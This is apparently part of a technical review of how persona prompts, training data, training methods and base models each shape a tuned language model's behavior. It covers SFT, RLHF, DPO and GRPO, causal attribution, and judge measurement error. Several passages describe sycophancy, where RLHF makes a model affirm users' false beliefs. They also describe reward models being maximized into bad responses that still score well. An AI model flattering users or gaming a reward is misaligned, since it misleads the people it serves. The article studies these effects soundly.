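# Separating the effects of persona prompts, training data and training method on the behavior of tuned language models

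## The persona, the data and the training method

Developers make a tuned language model, such as a chat assistant, by taking a model that has learned to predict text and training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain manner. An assistant may flatter its user, refuse a request, joke or lean toward one political side. The cause may be the persona (the character the model plays), the data developers trained it on, or the training method (the procedure that used those data to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output). Because all three affect the finished model, it is hard to tell what produced a given behavior.

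Tuning changes a model's behavior a great deal. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model from Meta, outputs George W. Bush's name and then off-topic text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of that model, outputs two sentences with the name and the dates of office. Both models had the same pretraining, so the difference comes from the tuning and the chat format that goes with it.

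### From pretraining to a deployed assistant

In pretraining, developers show a neural network a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 7 billion weights on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and finally on 50 billion to teach it to handle long documents. The result is called a base model. This one had already seen assistant-like text before any tuning began, because the 100-billion-token phase deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning.

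In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the next stage, developers train the base model to reproduce example responses. They put every example into a chat template, a fixed format whose markers separate the system message, the user's turns and the assistant's turns. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, needed about 10,000 examples by Lambert's account, and Tülu 3 needed about a million.

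Preference tuning uses comparisons instead of examples to copy. Each comparison is a preference pair, made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Developers can use these pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rejection-sampling fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO), all described below. Although RLHF is named for human feedback, another language model supplies the labels in many current datasets.

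Many recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the technique as RLHF with a fixed rule in place of the learned scorer. In OLMo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues also included general chat prompts, for which no program can check the answer, and had a language model, Qwen3 32B, grade the responses from 0 to 1. These prompts make up about a fifth of the reinforcement-learning set for the reasoning model and almost three tenths of the set for the chat model. This stage can therefore also shift a model's style toward responses that the grading model scores highly.

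The order of training stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how tuning changes the way models report what they represent, lists the stages for Apertus 1.5 8B as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order. Lambert describes some newer recipes in which developers train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to match all of them.

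The weights usually stay fixed at deployment, but a company or a customer can change the text around the user's question by writing a system prompt. This prompt comes before the conversation, and the user normally does not see it. The company or customer may use it to give the date, correct an unwanted habit, or instruct the model to talk like a pirate.

### Three ways for a persona to enter

The pirate instruction is a persona prompt, which is text in the model's context that specifies what character to play. A persona prompt added at the time of use does not change the model's weights, and whoever wrote it can delete it and ask the question again.

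A persona prompt can also be present during training. If the training examples pair pirate instructions with pirate talk, the model learns to talk like a pirate when instructed to, and it may or may not carry some of that talk over to conversations without the instruction. Developers do not always plan to include persona prompts. When Ettinger and colleagues gathered real user conversations as reinforcement-learning prompts, they found a lot of role-play. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 samples, and another, Monika, appeared 1,243 times. They limited every character to at most ten appearances.

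Finally, training can put a character into the model's weights, so that the model shows it without any prompt. Lambert describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that researchers tuned to have different personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, they all refuse, as does the original. The original does so in one flat sentence, while the sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic version uses an image of rivers carving stone. A study would find a large effect of character here if it scored tone, but none if it counted refusals.

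The routes can overlap. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, has described a procedure, quoted by Lambert, in which researchers write down traits and the model then generates user questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. The model uses the description of the character to produce the data, and training then puts the character into the weights, so the model has a persona even when its system prompt is empty.

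Several public datasets have "persona" in their names, such as the Tülu 3 set of persona prompts for mathematics. In those names, "persona" means an imagined person whose description helps a model write varied questions, not a character that the assistant is to play.

### What counts as data

An experimenter can separately change the prompts in the training data, the responses, and the labels that rank or score those responses. Datasets also differ in who or what produced each part. Most responses in current open datasets come from other language models, which have their own characteristic ways of responding.

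For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took most of the mathematics and code responses from QwQ-32B and generated the chat and safety responses with DeepSeek R1. If that version of OLMo 3 declines a request in a certain tone, DeepSeek R1 is an obvious possible source. The team also removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values and responses that mentioned other developers, and added 290 prompts about the model's identity. Each of these steps is a decision about the model's character, although the team lists them as data cleaning.

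*OLMo-Detect* describes how the makers of OLMo 2, the preceding generation, built preference pairs with a method adapted from Tülu 3. They collected responses from 20 outside models and from their own partly trained model, and GPT-4o scored each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. They used the response with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the others. Responses from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and the rest are off-policy.

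For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the judge. They always took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected response from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, so "chosen" in this dataset means "written by the larger model", whether or not anyone would prefer that response. The data for the chat version mixes such pairs with pairs that a GPT judge labeled. Lambert notes that GPT-4 and similar models also have biases as judges, tending to favor long answers and answers that resemble their own.

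### The base model as a fourth factor

The effects of persona, data and training method depend on the base model. Ettinger and colleagues cite a case from earlier work on reinforcement learning. If a base model's training text already contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its test score as much as correct rewards do. An experimenter who saw only the rise would credit the rewards, though the base model explained much of it.

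Every comparison of personas, data or methods therefore has to either hold the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one point in training) fixed or vary it on purpose. Using the same base model is not enough, because two models derived from it can have different weights at the start of the stage under study.

### The objectives

A training method consists largely of an objective, which is a quantity that training raises or lowers, and a rule for where the responses come from. Some authors call the method the optimizer. Let $x$ be the prompt, including any system prompt, and $y$ a response made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$ given $x$. A persona prompt is then part of $x$, and a trained character is encoded in $\theta$. The data are a set $D$ of prompts with responses or pairs of responses,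 and the method is the choice among the formulas that follow.

SFT minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the dataset, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the response before position $t$. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the example response. It is the loss of pretraining with one change, as Lambert explains: the sum usually leaves out the tokens of the prompt. A model that trains on pirate instructions learns to answer them and gets no practice in writing them.

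RLHF needs a reward model, a network with its own weights $\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. Developers fit it to preference pairs, with $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big).$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, the probability that the labeler would prefer it is 73 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 5 can't be interpreted without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

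The language model then trains against the scores. RLHF maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The expression $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model being trained generates the responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over these responses, and it measures how far the model has moved from that checkpoint. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and maximizing its score without a penalty will produce bad responses that still score well.

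Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same reward model but no reinforcement learning. The model generates $N$ responses to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30 or more, the reward model scores them, and the developers run ordinary SFT on the best ones. Developers can choose the best responses per prompt or overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt leaves all five prompts in the training set, while keeping the five best responses overall takes two from one prompt and none from another. Changing the selection rule therefore also changes the training data, and a larger $N$ makes the selection stricter.

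DPO does away with the separate reward model. Its starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

in which the ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward $r(x,y)$. The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The reward-model loss uses differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

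$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The term $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the change that training has made in the log-probability of a response, and the loss falls as this term increases for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but they can still produce different models because RLHF scores new responses from the model as it changes, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

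Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that many RLVR stages use. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each response receives an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{sd}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training maximizes the group average of $\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$ minus the same KL penalty as before. Here $\rho_i$ is the response's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it, and the clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio more than about $\varepsilon$ away from 1. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. With this change, if one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the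 rest earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so the team filters such groups out.

### One preference pair under three methods

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is surely visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. A model other than the one being tuned writes two responses. A labeler chooses the one that politely says the wall is not visible and rejects the one that agrees and compliments the user's knowledge.

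RLHF uses the pair only to train the reward model, so the language model never trains on the wording of either response. The language model generates its own answers to this and other prompts, and training favors those that the reward model rates as similar to what labelers choose. The effect of the pair therefore depends largely on what the reward model learned from it. The reward model may have learned to favor correcting the user's mistake, being polite, or, if the corrections in the dataset are longer than the agreements, simply writing more.

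Rejection sampling also uses the preference pair only to train the reward model. The language model writes, for example, sixteen answers about the Great Wall, and SFT trains it to imitate the one with the highest score. The other fifteen are discarded, and nothing in the loss directly lowers their probability. If all sixteen flatter the user, the model learns to imitate the least flattering one. RLHF has the same limitation at this prompt, since it can only reinforce answers the model itself generates.

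DPO trains on the texts of both responses without having the model write anything. The model is therefore trained on the correction even if it would never have produced it, and also on the sentence length, hedges and punctuation of whatever model wrote it. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model gives the correction a log-probability of −40 and the flattery −35. The loss begins at 0.69, as it does for any pair. If training moves the two values to −38 and −45, the loss falls to 0.26. It also falls to 0.26 if they move to −42 and −49, but then the correction has become less likely too, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says that its practical effect is not well known.

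One could also run plain SFT on only the chosen response, which is a useful control because it keeps the preferred text but removes the contrast with the rejected one.

### Two model families with public data and checkpoints

To vary one factor while holding the others fixed, a researcher needs the data, the code and the models from before and after each training stage. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not release all of these. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from a few open model families, especially Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI and its academic partners.

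In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes. They released a checkpoint after each training stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR), along with a reward model, the training code and the datasets. All sizes share one SFT mixture, but each has its own preference mixture, so differences between the 8B and 70B models after DPO may come from the preference data as well as from size. Meta has not released the pretraining data.

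OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced on November 20, 2025, fills that gap. Ettinger and colleagues published the pretraining text as well, and they tuned the base models along several lines. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first.

| Line | Sizes | Starting checkpoint | Public checkpoints after tuning |
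|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 base | SFT, DPO, final (RLVR) |
| OLMo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | OLMo 3 base | SFT, DPO, final |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7B, 32B | OLMo 3 Think, after SFT | SFT, DPO, final |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | OLMo 3 base | one model each for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and one for a mix |

Ettinger and colleagues began the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint because this gave better results. *Represented but misread* describes Think and Instruct as two lines from the same base model, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, draws its chain of checkpoints from the base directly to Instruct SFT. Both descriptions are right about the ancestry but omit the Think SFT stage. The step from base to Instruct SFT therefore contains two rounds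 of SFT on two datasets, the first of which consisted of more than two million examples of written-out reasoning, mostly generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

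## Turning "what caused this behavior?" into a comparison

Suppose a chat assistant mocks a user for a spelling mistake, and its developer blames the sarcastic persona in the system prompt. Whether the developer is right depends on what the prompt would otherwise have contained. The sarcastic persona may make mockery much more common than an empty system prompt would, but rarer than an insult comedian persona would. Holland (1986) stated the general point in *Statistics and Causal Inference*: "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause."

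Holland wrote $Y_t(u)$ for the outcome that a unit $u$ (a patient, a pupil, a machine) would have under a treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ for its outcome under a control $c$. The effect of the treatment on that unit is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Nobody can observe both terms, because a child who spends fourth grade in a new arithmetic program can't also spend it in the old one. Researchers who study language models can copy a checkpoint, train the two copies differently and compare them. Unlike two children, the copies start out identical, so the main remaining source of noise is the randomness of training and of sampling responses.

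### The notation

Let $Y(p, d, m, b)$ be the share of responses that show the behavior when the model has persona prompt $p$, training data $d$, training method $m$ and base model $b$. The test prompts and the scoring rule stay the same throughout. The effect of changing the persona prompt from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is then

$$Y(p_1, d, m, b) - Y(p_0, d, m, b),$$

and the effects of the data, the method and the base model have the same form, with a different argument changing each time. Persona prompts inside the training examples belong to $d$. A trained character has no argument of its own, since it is something that $d$ and $m$ produce from $b$.

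The result of a comparison can depend on the settings held fixed. A persona prompt's effect in a model trained on one dataset may not hold in a model trained on another. If two factors change at once, the comparison can't separate their effects. Comparisons between assistants from different companies usually have this problem.

The control also has to be something a researcher can run. An empty system prompt is an easy control, but a "no data" control is harder. DPO without preference pairs and SFT without examples both leave the starting checkpoint unchanged, so the training method makes no difference. Experimenters therefore usually compare one dataset with another of the same size.

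### Four questions that sound alike

"The persona caused it" can mean that adding the persona is enough to produce the behavior (sufficiency), or that the behavior disappears without it (necessity). It can also be a claim about the size of the persona's average effect, or about how the persona produces the behavior.

For a behavior that appears only some of the time, sufficiency and necessity become probabilities. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance that a case with neither the cause nor the outcome would have had the outcome if the cause had been present. The probability of necessity is the chance that a case with both would not have had the outcome if the cause had been absent.

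A factor can be enough to produce a behavior without being strictly necessary for it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examined a direction in a language model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) that correlated with derailed responses. Adding the direction produced the behavior. The researchers then removed it at all 80 layers and tested the model on two sets of 50 items. Nine responses in one set and five in the other were still derailed, so the direction accounts for most of the behavior but is not strictly necessary. As a control, removing a random direction instead changed the text of more than 40 of the 50 responses in each set but left the behavior in place, so the drop in derailed responses was not just a result of disturbing the model.

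*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), a study of how planted information contaminates a system's output, found the reverse pattern. It tested three mechanisms in all eight on/off combinations. Contamination was 0% in every combination without name binding, so name binding was necessary in that setup. The other two mechanisms had negligible effects on average, and in one model adding propagation to name binding lowered contamination from 95% to 70%. The study doesn't settle whether those two mechanisms work together, because contamination was zero in the half of the combinations without name binding, whatever the other settings.

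An average effect can hide all of this. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five design changes in a small language model, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations and training each one twice with different seeds. Adding one of the changes, a gate on the attention layers, to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, well inside the noise margin of 0.0043. The first result is a reason to add the gate to the plain model, but neither result is much help to someone who already uses the other four changes, because Sengupta did not run the model with those four and no gate. Holland also warned that when effects vary a lot from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about.

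Running only 16 combinations leaves some effects mixed together, as skipping combinations always does. In Sengupta's selection, the measured effect of the gate includes any joint effect of the other four changes. Separating the two requires running more combinations, because repeating the same 16 can't do it.

The question about the path concerns the steps in between. In RLHF, preference pairs influence the language model only through the reward model, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. For a given prompt, let $q$ be the share of agreeing responses before RLHF and $q'$ the share afterward. Let $w_{\text{agree}}$ and $w_{\text{correct}}$ be the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses, where $r$ is the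 reward. If RLHF reaches its ideal solution, their result rearranges to

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{w_{\text{agree}}}{w_{\text{correct}}}.$$

The preference data enter through the rewards, and the starting model enters through $q$ and the responses that the averages cover. Suppose the ratio of the averages is 2. A model that agreed half the time before training then agrees 67% of the time afterward, while a model that agreed 2% of the time rises to just under 4%. The same bias in the reward adds about 17 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, so "the preference data caused it" is an incomplete explanation because the size of the change also depends on the starting model.

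A researcher can test a path by holding the middle step fixed and varying what comes after it. Shapira and colleagues fixed the reward model and varied only how many responses they sampled per prompt before keeping the highest-scoring one. With more samples, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher on average, and fell on prompts where it scored correction higher. This supports the step from reward to behavior, but testing the step from human labels to reward requires a separate experiment that varies the labels.

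### A two-by-two example

In a hypothetical experiment, a developer uses SFT to train two copies of a base model, one on ordinary forum replies and the other on the same number of replies that ridicule people's mistakes. The developer then tests each model with and without a sarcastic persona prompt and counts the responses that mock the user.

| | Ordinary replies | Ridiculing replies |
|---|---|---|
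| No persona prompt | 10% | 20% |
| Sarcastic persona prompt | 20% | 60% |

Adding the persona to the model with ordinary data raises mockery by 10 points. Adding it to the model with ridiculing data raises mockery by 40. The data behave the same way, with 10 points when they come first and 40 when they come last. The interaction is the amount by which the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones:

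$$60 - 20 - 20 + 10 = 30 \text{ points}.$$

Ablation studies commonly change one component at a time, which would miss this interaction. If the developer starts from the top left cell and adds each factor alone, the two effects are 10 points each, but the total rise is 50. If the developer starts from the bottom right cell and removes each factor alone, the two effects are 40 points each, which add up to 80. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) switches several components of a coding agent together because single-factor ablations would not reveal whether two of them help only in combination.

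The table also limits how necessary and sufficient the persona could be for the mockery. With both factors, 60 out of 100 responses mock the user, but only 20 would without the persona. At least 40 of the 60 therefore depended on the persona, so its probability of necessity is at least 67%. It could be as high as 100%, since the 20 responses that mock without the persona need not be among the 60 that mock with it. Likewise, of the 80 responses that would be harmless without the persona, it would turn between 40 and 60 into mockery, so its probability of sufficiency is between 50% and 75%, and the rates alone can't narrow either range.

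### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

The same calculation also gives the ridiculing data a probability of necessity of at least 67%. Together, the persona and the data account for at least 133% of the mockery because many responses needed both factors, and each of those counts once for the persona and once for the data.

Epidemiologists have known for decades that the shares of an outcome attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, explain this with the lights in a house, which need a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Without any one of these there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the shares add up to 500%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites real estimates of the share of deaths from esophageal cancer due to each of five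 risk factors, from 39.1% for smoking down to 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, without counting any other causes.

Wensink and colleagues also show how a necessary cause can look unimportant. Phenylketonuria requires both a mutated gene and a certain amino acid in the diet. All human diets contain the amino acid, so genes explain all the variation in who gets the disease. On an imagined planet where everyone has the mutation but only some diets contain the amino acid, diet would explain all of it, though the biology is the same. Likewise, if every model in a study has trained on the same ridiculing replies, those replies explain none of the differences between the models, however much they contribute to the mockery. *Unraveling Causality* uses the component-cause picture to address "why does it happen?" and a difference between two settings to address "what if?".

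Readers who still want one number per factor, with the numbers adding up to the total change, can use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The persona contributes 10 points in one order and 40 in the other, so its Shapley value is 25. The value for the data is also 25, and the two add up to the full rise of 50.

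*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the requirements that only this division meets. The shares must sum to the total, two factors that always contribute equally must get equal shares, a factor that never contributes must get zero, and when two outcomes are added together, each factor's share of the result must equal the sum of its shares of the two outcomes. These requirements are reasonable, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the value is unique only because people chose these axioms, and that dropping one allows other divisions. In the invented table, changing one factor moves the rate by 10 points or by 40, never by 25. The Shapley value is 25 because it splits the 30-point interaction equally between the two factors. The esophageal cancer paper instead gave the interactions shares of their own. Doing the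 same for the mockery would mean reporting 10 points for the persona, 10 for the data and 30 for the combination, and the reader could rebuild the table from those numbers.

### The interaction depends on the scale

The 30 points come from adding and subtracting percentages. A researcher could also use odds (the share of responses with the behavior divided by the share without it) or their logarithm. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the formulas and notes that having no interaction on one scale implies having one on another.

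In the invented example, the odds are 1/9 with neither factor and 1/4 with either one alone, so each factor multiplies the odds by 2.25. With no interaction on the log-odds scale, both factors together would give odds of $1/9 \times 2.25 \times 2.25 = 0.5625$, or about 36%. The actual 60% is far above that, so an interaction remains. If the result with both factors had been 36%, there would be a positive interaction of 6 points on the percentage scale, none on the log-odds scale, and a negative one for ratios of percentages, since doubling 10% twice gives 40%. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale.

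This happens in real training experiments. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved 9.1% of a set of optimization problems. SFT alone raised this to 34.1%. The paper also tested DPO and GRPO, each with and without SFT first. The last two columns below are calculated from the resulting accuracies.

| Method | Without SFT | After SFT | Predicted after SFT, no interaction in points | Predicted after SFT, no interaction in log-odds |
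|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.9% | 40.2% | 43.9% | 55% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 58.3% | 48.5% | 61% |

DPO and SFT together achieve less than their separate effects predict, in both percentage points and log-odds. For GRPO, the result depends on the scale. GRPO adds 14.4 percentage points without SFT and 24.2 after it, so SFT makes GRPO more effective by that measure. In log-odds, GRPO and SFT together achieve slightly less than their separate effects predict, so SFT if anything makes GRPO less effective.

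The choice of scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit a researcher who wants to know how many more users will encounter the behavior. Log-odds suit comparisons between models with very different starting rates, and in the ideal RLHF solution above, the reward adds a term to the log-odds. In either case, the researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results and report all four rates so that others can redo the calculation.

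### Carry-over between training stages

All the combined models in that experiment went through SFT first. A model trained with DPO and then SFT could have had quite different accuracy, so "SFT and DPO" describes two possible cells of the table.

Holland gave a name, causal transience, to the assumption that exposing a unit to one condition does not change how it responds later. It holds for a light switch, and it holds for a persona prompt as long as each test starts a new conversation, because the prompt leaves the weights alone. Training breaks it by design. If $M_0$ is the base model and stage $k$ uses data $d_k$ and method $m_k$, then

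$$M_k = T(M_{k-1}, d_k, m_k),$$

where $T$ stands for running the training. The model that a stage inherits is one of its inputs.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a training method can depend on the training that came before it. The paper studies on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes responses and a larger teacher model provides a training signal for every token. Distillation from a 14-billion-weight teacher raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and science questions by 10.3 points. When a copy that RLVR had already improved to 38.5% was distilled from the same teacher, its accuracy fell to 28.4%. The RLVR copy did come to resemble the teacher more closely, so the training was achieving its own objective while accuracy dropped.

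A checkpoint's score is also a poor predictor of how well it will perform after further training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which checkpoints with higher accuracy after SFT ended up weaker than the others after identical reinforcement learning.

A single chain of checkpoints therefore can't separate the effect of one training stage from the effects of the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and so compares five training sequences, including DPO before GRPO and the reverse. The order of the stages is another factor to vary or hold fixed.

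It also complicates the Shapley value. A Shapley calculation averages over every order in which the factors could be counted, and some of those orders could not happen in practice. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, object that the usual calculation values a late-stage dataset as if it could arrive before the checkpoint on which it was used. They count only the orders that fit the documented pipeline. In the invented example, the training data always come before a persona prompt added at the time of use, so this rule gives the data 10 points and the persona 40, instead of the 25 each that they got from the full average. The four rates in the table are the same under both methods.

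### A template for an attribution claim

A claim that others can test needs to fill in these blanks:

> Changing *factor* from *setting A* to *setting B* changes the rate of *behavior* from *x* to *y* on *test prompts* under *scoring rule*. The model started from *checkpoint* and used *persona prompt, data, method and order of stages*.

With the invented numbers, the sentence could read: "Changing the system prompt from empty to the sarcastic persona, in a model trained from base model B with one round of SFT on the ridiculing replies, changes the rate of mockery from 20% to 60%, on 500 questions with spelling mistakes and as judged by a majority vote of three raters." Another team can test this claim by running the same comparison and checking whether the rate changes. The claim does not cover a model with ordinary training data, where the same change of prompt raises the rate by only 10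 percentage points.

Some claims need more than one such sentence. A claim about an interaction needs all four rates and the scale on which they are compared. A claim about an average needs a list of the combinations averaged. A claim about a path needs to identify the step in between, such as the reward model, and the run in which the researchers held that step fixed or replaced it.

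## Measuring the behavior and the noise between training runs

The claim that a sarcastic persona raises mockery from 20% to 60% depends on the rule for recognizing mockery and on how much both rates would change if the developer retrained the model with only a different seed. A researcher has to define the rule and measure this variation before running any ablation, because an error in either can be larger than the effect under study.

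### Which responses count

A definition of mockery must exclude cases where mockery is appropriate. If a user asks the assistant to roast an essay, a mocking response follows the instruction, and counting it would attribute ordinary instruction-following to the persona. Likewise, agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. A good test set therefore includes users who are right and users who are wrong, for example one who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and one who thinks it isn't. Including both distinguishes a model that follows the user's opinion from one that contradicts whatever the user says. Even careful definitions can differ, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three separate measures of sycophancy.

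*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model". A response counted as a disclaimer if the model denied its own inner experience or capabilities or described them as limited. Claims to have feelings and broken text were each put in a separate category. The models almost never referred to themselves when asked ordinary factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works. The definition does not separate needless disclaimers from accurate ones, and a disclaimer may be a good answer when someone asks a model what it feels like to be itself.

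### Checking an automated judge

Studies with thousands of responses usually have another language model label them. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of the behavior, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it marks) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves unmarked). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate $p$ that the judge will report on average, and the correction that follows from it:

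$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge would measure true mockery rates of 20% and 60% as 42% and 66%, reducing the measured effect from 40 points to 24. The correction recovers the true rates, but it needs estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$ from human-labeled responses. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 such labels narrow the 95% interval to under 10 points when this judge marks 30% of a very large test set as positive.

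So far the judge has had the same error rates on every model. Suppose instead that it mislabels harmless sarcasm as mockery, and its specificity drops from 0.9 without the persona prompt to 0.7 with it. If the true rate of mockery is 20% in both conditions, the judge reports 26% and 42%, so the persona seems to increase mockery by 16 points when it has no effect.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of this kind in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval: 7.9 to 17.3 points behind). Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the error larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus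 one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true gap. Fiedler concludes that researchers should report the judge's error rates for each model and make weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

An ablation therefore needs human labels for responses from every arm (every version of the model under comparison), preferably from people who don't know which arm they are reading. Maczan labeled 87 of 9,600 responses by hand and agreed with the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on every disclaimer. The judge came from a company with no model in the test, which avoids the risk of a judge favoring its own family. Maczan attributes the perfect agreement to how obvious disclaimers are. Condescension would be harder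 to label. The 87 labels also average fewer than four for each combination of the eight models and three conditions. Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with unreliable labels measures its agreement with the annotator, and that the annotator's errors carry over into any correction.

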